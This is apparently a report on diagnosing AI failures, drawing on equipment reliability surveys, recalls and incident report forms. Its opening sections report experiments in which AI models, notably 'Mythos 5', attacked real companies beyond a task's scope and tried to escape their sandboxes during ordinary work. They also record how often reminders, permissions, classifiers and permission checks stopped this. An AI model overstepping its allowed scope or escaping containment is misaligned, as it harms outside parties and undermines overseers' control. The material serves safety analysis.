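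Mythos 5's behaviour did change when researchers made a more explicit edit, adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and not a copy. The model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. In those runs it was still pursuing the same plan, but trying to avoid real systems.

Researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had received it:

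| Position of the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last item before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue in the same direction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. This casts some doubt on its suggestion in July that a clear scope in the original prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. Some of these transcripts contain about 2,000 actions, so an instruction at the start could be far back by the time it matters. But the experiment began when the model was already off course, and a clear instruction at the start might have stopped it from getting there.

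The other models responded to different edits. For Opus 4.7, the important condition was whether it had permission. It had already recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise. It interacted with the company's system in about 69% of unedited runs and 67% of runs with an added record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and most of that was reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

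Giving the internal research model permission to stop made a large difference. When researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When they resampled from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs. Permission to stop seems to work better before the model has started looking for another way to proceed.

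The same model decided to stop attacking a real company, but when Anthropic resampled from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, which makes the original decision less reassuring. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But its decisions may be correlated, so a run that continues past the first ten actions could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are closer to independent or correlated.

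The edited transcripts in these experiments already contain many of the model's earlier actions, which may make it more likely to continue than it would be in a fresh run. The simulated tool results are imperfect, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between edits than in any single percentage, and an investigator needs those comparisons to identify a trigger.

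*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* uses a similar comparison to study a different failure. Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models pairs of scenarios that differed only in an update that made the usual safe action harmful. For example, a rule against interfering with running programs becomes dangerous when one of them is encrypting a company's files. On average, models that chose the usual action in the first scenario chose it again after the update 32% of the time. The researchers examined written explanations from 11 models, and for ten of those models, every failed answer acknowledged the update. These models were too cautious, whereas Mythos 5 was too reckless, but in both cases a model could mention a new fact without acting on it.

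### Testing newer models

An operator that replaces Mythos 5 with a newer model also needs to know whether the failure remains. Anthropic tested eight models in scenarios run by an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up a simulated environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model could solve a security exercise only by going outside the exercise's stated scope. In another, it had ordinary software or data work that it could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in.

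| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both scenarios, but its own figures show a higher rate of sandbox escapes for Sonnet 4.6. The second column is especially relevant to ordinary operators because none of the tasks it covers involved security testing. Mythos 5.1 never attempted to leave the sandbox but took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises, so a good result in one environment does not show that a model is safe in the other.

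Anthropic warns that the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor adapts to the model. Anthropic also does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur in real use, so the tests estimate the exposure formula's failure rate under harsh conditions but not those conditions' share of use.

Another problem is that the environments were simulated. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they correctly described the situation as fake in their reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training, or from greater awareness of being tested, in which case it may not carry over to real deployments.

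Anthropic has some evidence for the effect of training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, but now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

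AISI's separate investigation makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a response to an obvious simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning.

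### Which condition to name

The incidents and experiments together allow a rough assessment of each candidate trigger.

| Condition | In the four incidents | In AISI's tests | Evidence from changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test environment | Yes | No | None |
| Prompt denying internet access | Yes | No | An explicit correction stopped Mythos 5's original plan |
| Open internet path | Yes, by mistake | Yes, deliberately | None, but the models could not have reached outsiders without it |
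| No clear limit on targets | Yes | The prompt set some limits | Recent reminders and explicit prohibitions stopped most or all attacks |
| Task blocked or apparently impossible | In at least three | Mythos 5's first attempts failed | A permitted way to give up often ended the run |
| Safeguards switched off | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it tested |

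A warning that named only Irregular would have helped other developers find the open path, but it would not have covered AISI. Neither would a warning about false statements in the prompt. "Security testing" is also too narrow a description, because models tried to leave their sandboxes during ordinary coding. The best-supported description combines three conditions: the agent can reach systems outside its task, has trouble completing the task by permitted means, and has no effective limit or way to stop.

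Safeguards also affect exposure. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released models would have stopped all three incidents near the beginning, probably because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. The automatic permission checks in Claude Code were less consistent and would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Operators can't assume that such checks work equally well for every model and task.

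Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation and that the task has a solution. Prompts should name the permitted targets and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

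## Customer questionnaires and report forms

An operator usually knows which tools its agent can use and what task it was doing when something went wrong, but the developer has to ask. Makers and users of industrial equipment have dealt with this problem for much longer, because transformers and motors fail at customers' sites, under conditions the manufacturer may never have seen. They mainly use failure reports, which each describe one breakdown, and reliability surveys, which ask customers about all their equipment, including units that have worked without trouble.

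### Reporting a single failure

The *Failure Reporting Form for Power Circuit Breakers* is a typical failure report. A circuit breaker is a switch that can cut off the current in a power line when something goes wrong. The user mostly ticks boxes and fills in short blanks. The right-hand column gives the likely use of each answer.

| What the user enters | What an engineer can learn |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, type, serial number, and dates of shipping, installation and modernisation | Which design and version failed |
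| Reading of the operation counter | How much the breaker has worked, as opposed to how old it is |
| What the breaker was doing, such as interrupting a fault or switching a load | Whether one kind of work triggers the failure |
| Location, such as sea coast, high altitude or heavy contamination, and the weather at the time | Whether the surroundings trigger it |
| How the breaker responded, and which part was in trouble | The symptom, and where to look for the fault |
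| Date of the last maintenance, how the user corrected the problem, and whether it has happened before | Whether the failure comes back after a repair |
| Length of the outage and the repair | How much the failure matters |

The form has a separate section for the possible cause, which keeps the user's guess apart from the facts. The choices include design, shipping, wear, and animals or birds. Users can also tick "not obvious", so they don't have to invent a cause to complete the form.

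The user also states how many times the same trouble has occurred on this type of breaker, but not how many such breakers the company owns. Three earlier failures would be alarming at a company with 4 breakers and might be unremarkable at one with 400.

Car owners in the United States can report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on its Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. They identify the vehicle and the component, give the mileage and speed, and describe what happened, including any crash, fire or injury. An owner can't know how many similar cars have run without trouble, but when NHTSA investigates a suspected defect, it can ask the manufacturer how many of those vehicles it made. The failure rate therefore combines reports from owners with a total from the manufacturer, and the rates of many AI failures would also need data from different people.

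### Counting the equipment that did not fail

CIGRE, the international council on large electric systems, asks electricity companies for both halves. NS Energy's *A new assessment of power transformer reliability* describes a survey of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, that a CIGRE working group completed in 2015. Its questionnaire had two sections:

1. **All transformers in service.** Each company described its whole population by use, type, voltage, power rating, typical loading and period of manufacture.
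2. **Transformers that failed.** For each one, the company gave its identity and features, its years of service, its loading just before the failure, the part where the failure began, the cause, the consequences, how the company detected the failure, and what it did about it.

The working group received data on 964 major failures in 167,459 transformer-years from 58 companies in 21 countries, covering 1996 to 2010. One transformer-year is one transformer in service for one year. Dividing failures by transformer-years gives a failure rate of about 0.58% a year. The companies had supplied the number of transformers for only one year, so the group assumed that the number stayed constant over each company's reporting period of 3 to 11 years.

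The companies also had to agree on what counted as a failure. The group defined a major failure mainly as one that took a transformer out of service for more than seven days and usually required major repairs. It had first tried to combine existing national and company statistics, but these were based on different definitions. Many national surveys recorded how long the power was off without recording which part of the transformer had failed.

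CIGRE's *Transformer reliability survey* (2012) reports that incomplete or incompatible responses made CIGRE's first transformer survey, published in 1983, difficult to analyse. An attempt to update it ten years later failed for similar reasons. In the meantime, the 1983 survey's average failure rate of 2% a year had become an international benchmark.

A mistake in the count of working units distorts the failure rate as much as a mistake in the count of failures. An interim table from the later survey shows 7 failures in 219 transformer-years for substation transformers in the highest voltage class, or 3.2% a year. A note on a copy of CIGRE's interim report corrects this to 2,190 transformer-years and 0.32%, and the table's total agrees with the correction. The missing digit had made these transformers appear to fail about ten times as often as the others at high voltages.

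The 2015 survey also didn't ask for the age distribution of the transformers in service. CIGRE's *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability* explains that failure rates could not be compared without it, so the next survey asked for it. In that survey, 66 companies in 27 countries reported 1,204 major failures in more than 425,000 transformer-years, or about 0.28% a year. The risk of a failure serious enough to scrap the transformer accelerated after 20 years of service, while major failures in general rose only slowly with age.

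The questionnaire also asked how each transformer was used. Windings (the coils of wire inside) accounted for 48% of major failures in transformers that connect power stations to the grid, and 38% in substation transformers. The tap changer, which adjusts the voltage, accounted for 12% in power stations and 31% in substations. These figures are shares of failures rather than failure rates, so the lower share for tap changers in power stations could mean that they are more reliable there or that other parts fail more often. To tell which, an analyst has to count the transformers of each kind using the first section of the questionnaire.

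### Finding the work that wears out a circuit breaker

CIGRE's surveys of circuit breakers linked a higher failure rate to a particular kind of work. The first covered about 78,000 breaker-years at 102 electricity companies between 1974 and 1977. *Worldwide reliability surveys of high voltage circuit breakers* reports that the second covered 70,708 breaker-years at 132 companies between 1988 and 1991. CIGRE's *Final Report of the 2004-2007 International Enquiry on Reliability* counts 840 major and 6,655 minor failures in the third survey's 281,090 breaker-years.

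Answers to a question about duty in the third survey showed that breakers used to switch shunt reactors had major failures about ten times as often as other breakers. A shunt reactor is a coil that helps control the voltage on a power line, and its breaker may operate very frequently. Ito, Uzelac and colleagues explain in *CIGRE Reliability Survey on Equipment* that opening the breaker can produce a brief voltage surge, and that repeated surges may wear out its contacts and other parts in some designs. CIGRE followed up with a quick survey of the reactors' electrical properties to check whether the international test for such breakers was realistic.

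Failure reports alone might not have revealed this, because only a few percent of breakers switch reactors or capacitors. If reactor breakers were 2% of the total and failed ten times as often as the rest, they would account for about 17% of failures. An engineer who saw only the reports might conclude that the other 83% deserved more attention. To find the tenfold difference, the engineer would have to divide each group's failures by its total time in service.

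Average rates can hide other large differences. In the third survey, countries' major failure rates ranged from 0.06 to 2.92 per 100 breaker-years. Ito and colleagues say it is often hard to learn anything useful from averages that mix different designs, operating conditions and maintenance policies. But the companies had supplied their data on condition that it stayed confidential, so CIGRE published mostly worldwide averages and left countries anonymous. For its transformer survey, CIGRE didn't collect manufacturers' names at all. Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to answer, but it also kept them from finding out whether others with the same equipment had the same trouble.

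The fourth survey, a shorter one covering 2014 to 2017, collected only the numbers of units and major failures, because companies differed too much in how they defined and recorded minor ones. The data could still be used to compare groups of equipment. According to CIGRE's final report, some breakers of a specific design, in service for more than 35 years, had extremely high failure rates and raised the average for their type. But the survey didn't collect details of individual failures, so its data cannot show what had gone wrong inside the old breakers.

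### The IEEE's surveys of industrial plants

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) carried out a broader survey in 1971 and 1972. According to IEEE (2012), 30 companies reported 1,982 equipment failures at 68 plants in the United States and Canada. The survey was meant to help engineers choose between designs for a plant's power supply by weighing the price of a more reliable system against the cost of the outages it would prevent. It therefore produced a failure rate and an average downtime per failure for 74 categories of equipment.

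The questionnaire covered much more than that. *Report on Reliability Survey of Industrial Plants, Part III* (1974) covers the causes and types of failures and how urgently plants repaired them. *Report on Reliability Survey of Industrial Plants, Part V* (1974) covers climate, atmosphere, operating schedule, the age of equipment, and lost production. The operating schedule matters because a motor that runs all day does more work in a calendar year than one that runs for a single shift.

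Some of the results were disputed, so the IEEE went back to its respondents with narrower questions. *Report of Switchgear Bus Reliability Survey of Industrial Plants and Commercial Buildings* (O'Donnell, 1979) covers a new survey of switchgear buses, the metal bars that carry current inside switching equipment, after the earlier figures for bare and insulated bars caused some controversy. *Report of Large Motor Reliability Survey of Industrial and Commercial Installations* (1985) describes a repeat of the motor survey. One class of motors had heavily biased the earlier results, some of which looked unreasonable.

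The new motor survey recorded 360 failures in 5,085 motor-years, or about 7 per 100 motor-years. ReliaMag's *Electric Motor Failure Statistics* summarises the results, along with those of Thorsen and Dalva's 1995 survey of motors in the oil and petrochemical industries. The rates below are failures per 100 motor-years.

| Survey | Group with more failures | Group with fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
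| IEEE, 1985 | Below 720 revolutions per minute: 10.0 | 1,801 to 3,600 revolutions per minute: 5.2 |
| IEEE, 1985 | 5,001 to 10,000 horsepower: 21.7 | 500 to 5,000 horsepower: 7.3 |
| IEEE, 1985 | Excellent maintenance, at least once a year: 11.2 | Fair maintenance, less than once in two years: 7.2 |
| Thorsen and Dalva, 1995 | Minimum electrical protection: 7.1 | Built-in protection against overheating: 2.0 |

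The figure for the largest motors comes from only 10 failures in 46 motor-years. If the failures were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 40 per 100 motor-years, so the true rate would probably still be above 7.3. But they may not have been independent. In a 1982 survey of power stations, 872 motors had 1,227 failures, so many had failed more than once. One bad motor could have a large effect on a sample of ten failures.

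Well-maintained plants had a higher failure rate, which ReliaMag attributes to frequent inspections that found developing faults early. Failures at these plants caused a median of 8 hours of downtime, compared with 165 hours at the plants in the other group. Multiplying each failure rate by the median downtime gives very roughly 1 hour of downtime per motor-year at the well-maintained plants and 12 hours at the others. Good maintenance would have looked harmful if the questionnaire had collected only the number of failures.

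The 1982 survey also found that failures were concentrated at particular sites, with half of the failed motors in only 17% of the generating units. The group of units with the highest failure rate had about 9.5 failures per 100 motor-years, and the group with the lowest had about 0.9. Some variation would occur by chance, and sorting units by their results exaggerates it, but a difference this large is a good reason to investigate what the worst sites have in common.

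### How Intel screened its callers

The surveys used questions about how equipment was operated to find out why it failed. In late 1994, Intel used similar questions to decide who would get a replacement for a Pentium with the division bug. It believed that only heavy calculation carried much risk, so it set up a telephone line and asked callers about their work.

According to Gwennap, if a caller claimed to do heavy floating-point calculation, Intel sent a corrected chip and took a $400 deposit to make sure the old one came back. Intel tried to talk callers with typical business or home software out of a replacement, telling them, for example, that opening the computer to change the chip was more likely to cause a failure than the bug was.

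Accounts differ on how strict the screening was. According to Gwennap, Intel convinced most casual users that they didn't need a new chip, but would eventually send one to anyone who insisted. *Intel's $475 million error* says customers could get one only if they convinced an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. Intel may have become more lenient over time, or callers may have had different experiences.

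The screening angered customers, and many complained online. CNN reported on the bug on 22 November, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later, Intel offered a replacement to every owner of a flawed chip. The recall cost $475 million, whereas Gwennap had expected the original programme to cost less than $10 million.

Asking callers how they used their computers was a reasonable way for Intel to estimate exposure, but a bad way to decide who got a replacement chip. Intel could save money by deciding that a caller was not at risk, while the caller would bear the consequences if Intel was wrong. Callers also had to say how they would use the computer in future, which they might not know. Intel could not easily check the answers, so a caller who exaggerated could get a replacement more easily than one who was honest but unsure.

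Intel avoided these problems in its later order form by checking only for the fault and no longer asking about the trigger. Intel's *Pentium Processor Replacement Program* (1998) required customers to give their name and address, the make and model of their computer, and the speed of its processor, and to confirm the flaw with a program that identified the chip. Intel left each user to decide whether the flaw affected the accuracy of their work.

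How customers had used their Pentiums still mattered for work they had already done, because a new chip could not correct old results. Gwennap warned that mathematicians and some other researchers should treat their earlier Pentium calculations as suspect and would probably have to redo them. Similarly, AI developers can often repair a serving fault for every customer at once, without screening anyone, but they still need to know which operators should recheck old contracts, code or medical summaries.

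### Forms for AI failures

The shortest AI failure report is a click on the thumbs-down button next to an answer. Coding agents may also have a feedback command. OpenAI improved the one in Codex after complaints about quality. Both methods work inside the session, so the software can attach details that the user would struggle to remember, such as the exact version. At Anthropic, feedback also lets engineers see conversations that privacy controls would otherwise restrict.

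*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more detailed report form for outside researchers and users who find a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. The form draws on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. The reporter identifies the system, version, session and time, describes the flaw and its context, and can add evidence for reproducing it. The form also has a field for prevalence, a rough estimate of how often the flaw might occur, which is the closest thing in these forms to an exposure estimate. A researcher can test how often a prompt causes the failure, but usually can't know how often other people send such a prompt in their work.

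The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed the framework in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) to help countries and organisations describe incidents consistently, so that they could compare them. Its 29 criteria, 7 of them mandatory, mostly concern the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system and its task. Reports that use these criteria could show that a kind of harm is becoming more common in hospitals, for example, but not that it occurs only after a long pause in a session.

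The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty has had little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

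Both duties apply only to serious harm, such as a death, damage to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. An invented citation that a lawyer notices and deletes would not qualify, even if the same fault later caused serious harm elsewhere. The authorities will therefore miss the many minor cases that could help an investigator find what triggers a failure.

The table compares the information requested in equipment questionnaires with the usual fields in AI report forms. Reporters can add almost anything in free text, so the last column lists the information that would need an explicit question on the form.

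| Information | Equipment questionnaires | AI report forms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Type, serial number, year of manufacture | System and, in detailed forms, its version | Harness version, settings, service through which the operator bought the model |
| Hours and duty | Operation counter, years in service, application | Time of the failure, sometimes the session | Number of turns, largest context, longest pause |
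| Load | Loading just before the failure | No standard field | Server, type of chip, batch size |
| Surroundings | Location, contamination, weather | General context or industry | Connected tools, permissions, network access |
| Symptoms | What failed and how | Description of the output or harm | The output that the operator expected |
| Repair history | Past repairs, repeat failures | Sometimes the response to the incident | Whether the failure returned after a fix |
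| Units that did not fail | Number in service, by type and use | No count; at most an estimate of prevalence | Sessions under the same conditions that worked |

Operators could answer many of the missing questions from their own records, but an operator that rents a model can't see the conditions in the load row. If the form asked for batch size, these operators would leave it blank or guess. It would be more useful to ask for the identifier that many services attach to each request, or at least the exact time of the request. The developer could then look up the server and the batch, if it has kept the records.

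The count of sessions that worked is harder to replace, because often only the operator knows whether an answer was right. So the operator has to count successes as well as failures.

The invented law firm and parcel company show how much this would help. Both would report that their model sometimes ignores its instructions. Suppose the developer also asks each for its counts of failures and successes over 20 days, with conversations longer than 100,000 tokens counted separately. At the failure rates assumed earlier, the law firm would report about 24 failures in 600 long conversations and almost none in its short ones. The parcel company would report about 10 failures in a million short conversations. The failure rate is 4% in long conversations and about 0.001% in short ones, so length looks like part of the trigger.

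If the law firm also sends its request identifiers, the developer can separate the long conversations by server load. It would find about 4 failures among 400 conversations on quiet servers and 20 among 200 on busy ones. Neither company could find that difference from its own records alone.

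## Where operator reports mislead

The law firm's and parcel company's counts were exact because they were invented. Real operators notice only some of the model's failures, report only some of those, and sometimes report problems the model did not cause. A developer that treats the number of reports as the number of failures can easily misidentify what triggers the failure.

### Failures that nobody reports

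Before a failure reaches the developer, someone has to notice it and then take the trouble to report it. For genuine failures, therefore:

reported rate = true rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The last factor is the chance that someone who notices a failure reports it. The two groups of users below have the same failure rate, and all the figures are invented.

| | Programmers working interactively | Overnight document processing |
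|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of noticing a failure | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of reporting one that someone noticed | 25% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 2 |

Interactive use seems to fail ten times as often only because of differences in the people, mostly in how many of them are watching. An investigator who doesn't realize this might look for something in interactive sessions that triggers the failure.

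Car owners' complaints provide better evidence on what makes people report failures than anything yet available for AI. In the 1980s, thousands of American drivers told NHTSA, the car safety agency, that their cars had suddenly accelerated from a standstill and that the brakes had not stopped them. Owners of the Audi 5000 complained at an unusually high rate. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), a study done for the government, lists factors that make a driver more or less likely to report such an incident, including its severity, the warranty, the driver's income and education, and whether owners have formed a group or joined a lawsuit. Wealthier and better-educated people complain more, so an expensive car could have a higher complaint rate than a cheap one with the same fault.

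They also point out that many drivers who press the wrong pedal realise it and never complain, so the files contain mainly reports from drivers who did not realise. Something similar probably happens with AI models, since a user who sees that their own prompt was ambiguous has little reason to report the answer.

The best correction is to have a reviewer check a random sample of conversations instead of relying on users to report failures. In a sample of 500 overnight conversations, the reviewer should find about five failures, while users would have reported only 0.1 on average. Five failures in 500 gives an estimated rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the reported rate of two in 10,000 was far too low.

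If two people have already searched the same material separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the law firm's partners find 30 invented citations in a batch of contracts and a clerk finds 20, including 10 that the partners also found. The clerk found a third of the partners' citations. If the clerk found a third of all the invented citations, there were 60 in total, and both searches missed 20. This only works if the two searches are independent. If some citations are so obviously false that everyone catches them, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

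### Publicity

Publicity changes the share of incidents that people report, which makes it harder to tell from reports whether a failure is becoming more common. A developer could still see the trend if the bias in reports were steady. NHTSA assumes that each complaint represents a larger number of unreported incidents, and that the ratio stays constant if nothing else changes.

The clearest evidence comes from Toyota. In late August 2009, a Lexus ES350, made by Toyota, crashed near San Diego and killed four people after a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota announced a recall in early October and another in January 2010, and Congress held hearings soon after. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) examined complaints the agency had received from January 2000 to early March 2010. A keyword search and a manual review narrowed 426,911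 complaints on all subjects to 3,054 about unintended acceleration in Toyotas of the model years under study. The agency received 71% of these after the October recall, and 43% in February and March 2010 alone.

Much of this increase came from complaints about older incidents. Over the whole decade, people filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed only 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration that soon, and they filed 26% more than a year after the incident.

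Complaints about deaths rose even more sharply. In the almost ten years before the October recall, NHTSA had received 11 that possibly involved unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It received another 39 in the next five months, about 80 times the earlier monthly rate. Half of the new complaints were about incidents more than two years old. By the end of 2010 the total had reached 75, but only 21 included a specific allegation that the car had accelerated unintentionally. Many of the others came from relatives who wondered whether unintended acceleration could explain a crash.

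Audi's complaint rate also peaked when network television discussed the problem. Pollard and Sussman add that coverage can do more than remind people to complain. It can change what drivers believe happened to them, because someone who hears about a mysterious electronic fault may conclude that their own car had it. Coverage also made "sudden acceleration" a familiar term, which people then applied to sticking throttles, fast idling and other problems, inflating the statistics. Pollard and Sussman cite survey research in which consumers who believed that a manufacturer had hidden a defect were twice as likely to complain.

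An AI developer should expect the same after a widely shared post about a model getting worse, or after its own announcement of a bug. It can do several things about it:

- Sort reports by when the failure happened, and keep the count from before the publicity separate.
- Compare them with reports about unrelated problems. In 2010, complaints rose for every major car manufacturer and for other kinds of defect too, so part of Toyota's increase had nothing to do with acceleration.
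- Look for a record that customers create for another reason.

Toyota gave NHTSA nearly 430,000 warranty claims that might concern the electronic throttle, from almost 16 million vehicles. Owners of the Camry, the model with the most complaints, had made claims for 0.2% of throttle actuators. The claim rate was 25% for a defective Volvo throttle actuator that led to a recall some years earlier. Warranty claims are also biased, but a difference that large is hard to explain by television coverage.

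Sorting reports by date of incident only partly corrects for this. Publicity also makes people more likely to report new incidents, so even the counts of recent incidents in the Toyota files probably exaggerate the increase.

### Blaming the wrong part

Drivers in these cases usually said they had pressed the brake as hard as they could and the car had kept accelerating. Pollard and Sussman found physical evidence of brake failure in only a handful of the thousands of cars, and could think of no relevant way for brakes to fail and then repair themselves. They concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

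By 2010, many Toyotas contained event data recorders, which store the accelerator position and whether the brake lights were on in the seconds before a crash. NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles after alleged unintended acceleration.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| The incident was not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| A floor mat had trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| The driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

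In 29 of the last 39 cases, the recorder showed no braking at all, and in another 6 the brake lights came on only in about the last second. Some people disputed the recorders' accuracy, so NHTSA checked them against independent instruments on a test track. A more serious limitation is that the inspections may show less about the older Camry design. NHTSA describes recorders with this data in the 2007 to 2010 Camrys, but the 2002 to 2006 Camrys had more complaints.

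These drivers may have believed their own reports. Pollard and Sussman collect several explanations from psychologists. Pressing both pedals at once can feel much like pressing only the brake. A driver in an emergency may remember the movement they intended, because the brain is too busy to check what the foot actually did. Some drivers had head injuries that erased their memory of the last moments before the crash, and some may have altered the memory to protect their self-esteem.

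Experiments suggest that drivers do sometimes press the accelerator instead of the brake, though uncommonly. In three studies that Pollard and Sussman describe, experimenters surprised 331 people with a sudden increase in engine speed or power and recorded four cases of this error. Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990), in *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*, observed 26 pedal errors in tests with stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration, and concluded that such errors were more common than people generally assumed. Across millions of drivers, even a very rare error can produce thousands of complaints.

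Audi provided a further test by fitting some cars with a lock that makes the driver press the brake before shifting out of "Park". From September 1986 to November 1988, the complaint rate for these cars was about 60% lower than for Audis without the lock. Owners of both kinds had seen the same television programmes, so publicity does not easily explain the difference. If the engine had been at fault, a lock that only affects where drivers put their feet should have made little difference. But the lock may have reassured owners and made them less inclined to complain.

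The car can still contribute to a pedal error. Pollard and Sussman found that all the cars they measured with high complaint rates had pedals that were easy to confuse. Some Audi 5000s also had an electronic idle-control fault that could push the car forward for up to two seconds. The push was much too weak to match the drivers' descriptions, but it could have startled some of them into pressing the wrong pedal. A driver who blamed the car might then have been right about how the incident began but wrong about the rest.

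The same thing happens with equipment that customers return. Engineers record "no fault found" when a returned part works normally on the test bench, but that result alone does not show that the customer blamed the wrong part. For the 1989 study, engineers checked three cars that their owners said had accelerated by themselves. Two had nothing wrong with their cruise control, and the third car's cruise control did not work at all because of a badly adjusted switch. For the Toyota study, NHTSA reviewed analyses of 284 returned engine computers and found no way for them to produce the suspected electrical short.

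But a part can also pass because the test does not reproduce the trigger. Pollard and Sussman note that a poor solder joint can cause a fault too rare for a mechanic to find. Their team therefore ran cruise controls for several months while varying the temperature, the voltage and radio interference. The controls sometimes malfunctioned under strong interference, but none of the malfunctions would have opened the throttle significantly.

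Suspicion of computer hardware deserves particular care, because passing the manufacturer's tests is weaker evidence that a new chip works than it seems. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports from Google that at least ten times as many defective chips get through manufacturers' tests as the industry aims for, across all types of computing chip in data centres. It calls for methods to diagnose such chips quickly from the whole system's incorrect behaviour, which is also where an operator's complaint begins. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) similarly calls for better ways to detect and isolate processor cores that corrupt data without warning.

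A developer can estimate how far to trust operators' diagnoses by recording, for each part that operators blame, how often tests confirmed the fault there, how often they found it elsewhere, and how often they found nothing. The cases where tests found nothing are not all misdiagnoses, because they include faults that the tests failed to trigger.

Investigators can also come to distrust operator reports too much. Allan Kam, a former senior enforcement attorney at NHTSA, said that defect investigators treated the 1989 study as "the gold standard" and became extremely sceptical of complaints about sudden acceleration, according to ProPublica. The study was written before electronics controlled most of a car's functions. According to the National Academies' review of NHTSA's methods, the agency's defects office used criteria from the study to set aside complaints that looked like pedal errors,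 so that it could spend its time on the others. This is efficient as long as new faults do not produce complaints that look like pedal errors. Fully investigating a random sample of the rejected complaints would show whether the criteria still work.

### Reports with blank fields

An honest, accurate report can still leave out the condition the investigator needs. NHTSA identified 9,701 complaints about unintended acceleration across all manufacturers, but only 5,512 (57%) reliably showed the car's speed when the incident began. Speed was essential for distinguishing trapped pedals, which mostly caused trouble on highways, from pedal errors, which mostly happened while parking.

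Reports on AI medical devices in the United States have the same weakness. They go into MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined 943 reports on devices that use AI and found extensive missing information in four important fields. It counted blank fields and "No information" as missing, but "Not applicable" as complete. If some people wrote "Not applicable" when they didn't know, the count understates how much was missing.

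The categories are also too coarse to identify a trigger. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted MAUDE reports into 27 main types of device problem, one of which covers all software, including AI systems. A model that misses tumours on scans from one brand of scanner therefore falls into the same category as a program that fails to start. The study recorded only whether each type of problem had come up for a device, not how many times. It also had to search for reports by device and manufacturer name, so it could easily have missed reports with the wrong name.

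When some reports leave a field blank, the investigator should work out how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 100 operators report a failure. Forty say it happened in a long session, 20 say a short one, and 40 leave the question blank. Among those who answered, 67% had long sessions, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If only 10% of all sessions are long, even 40% would suggest that length matters. If half are long, the investigator needs more answers before drawing a conclusion.

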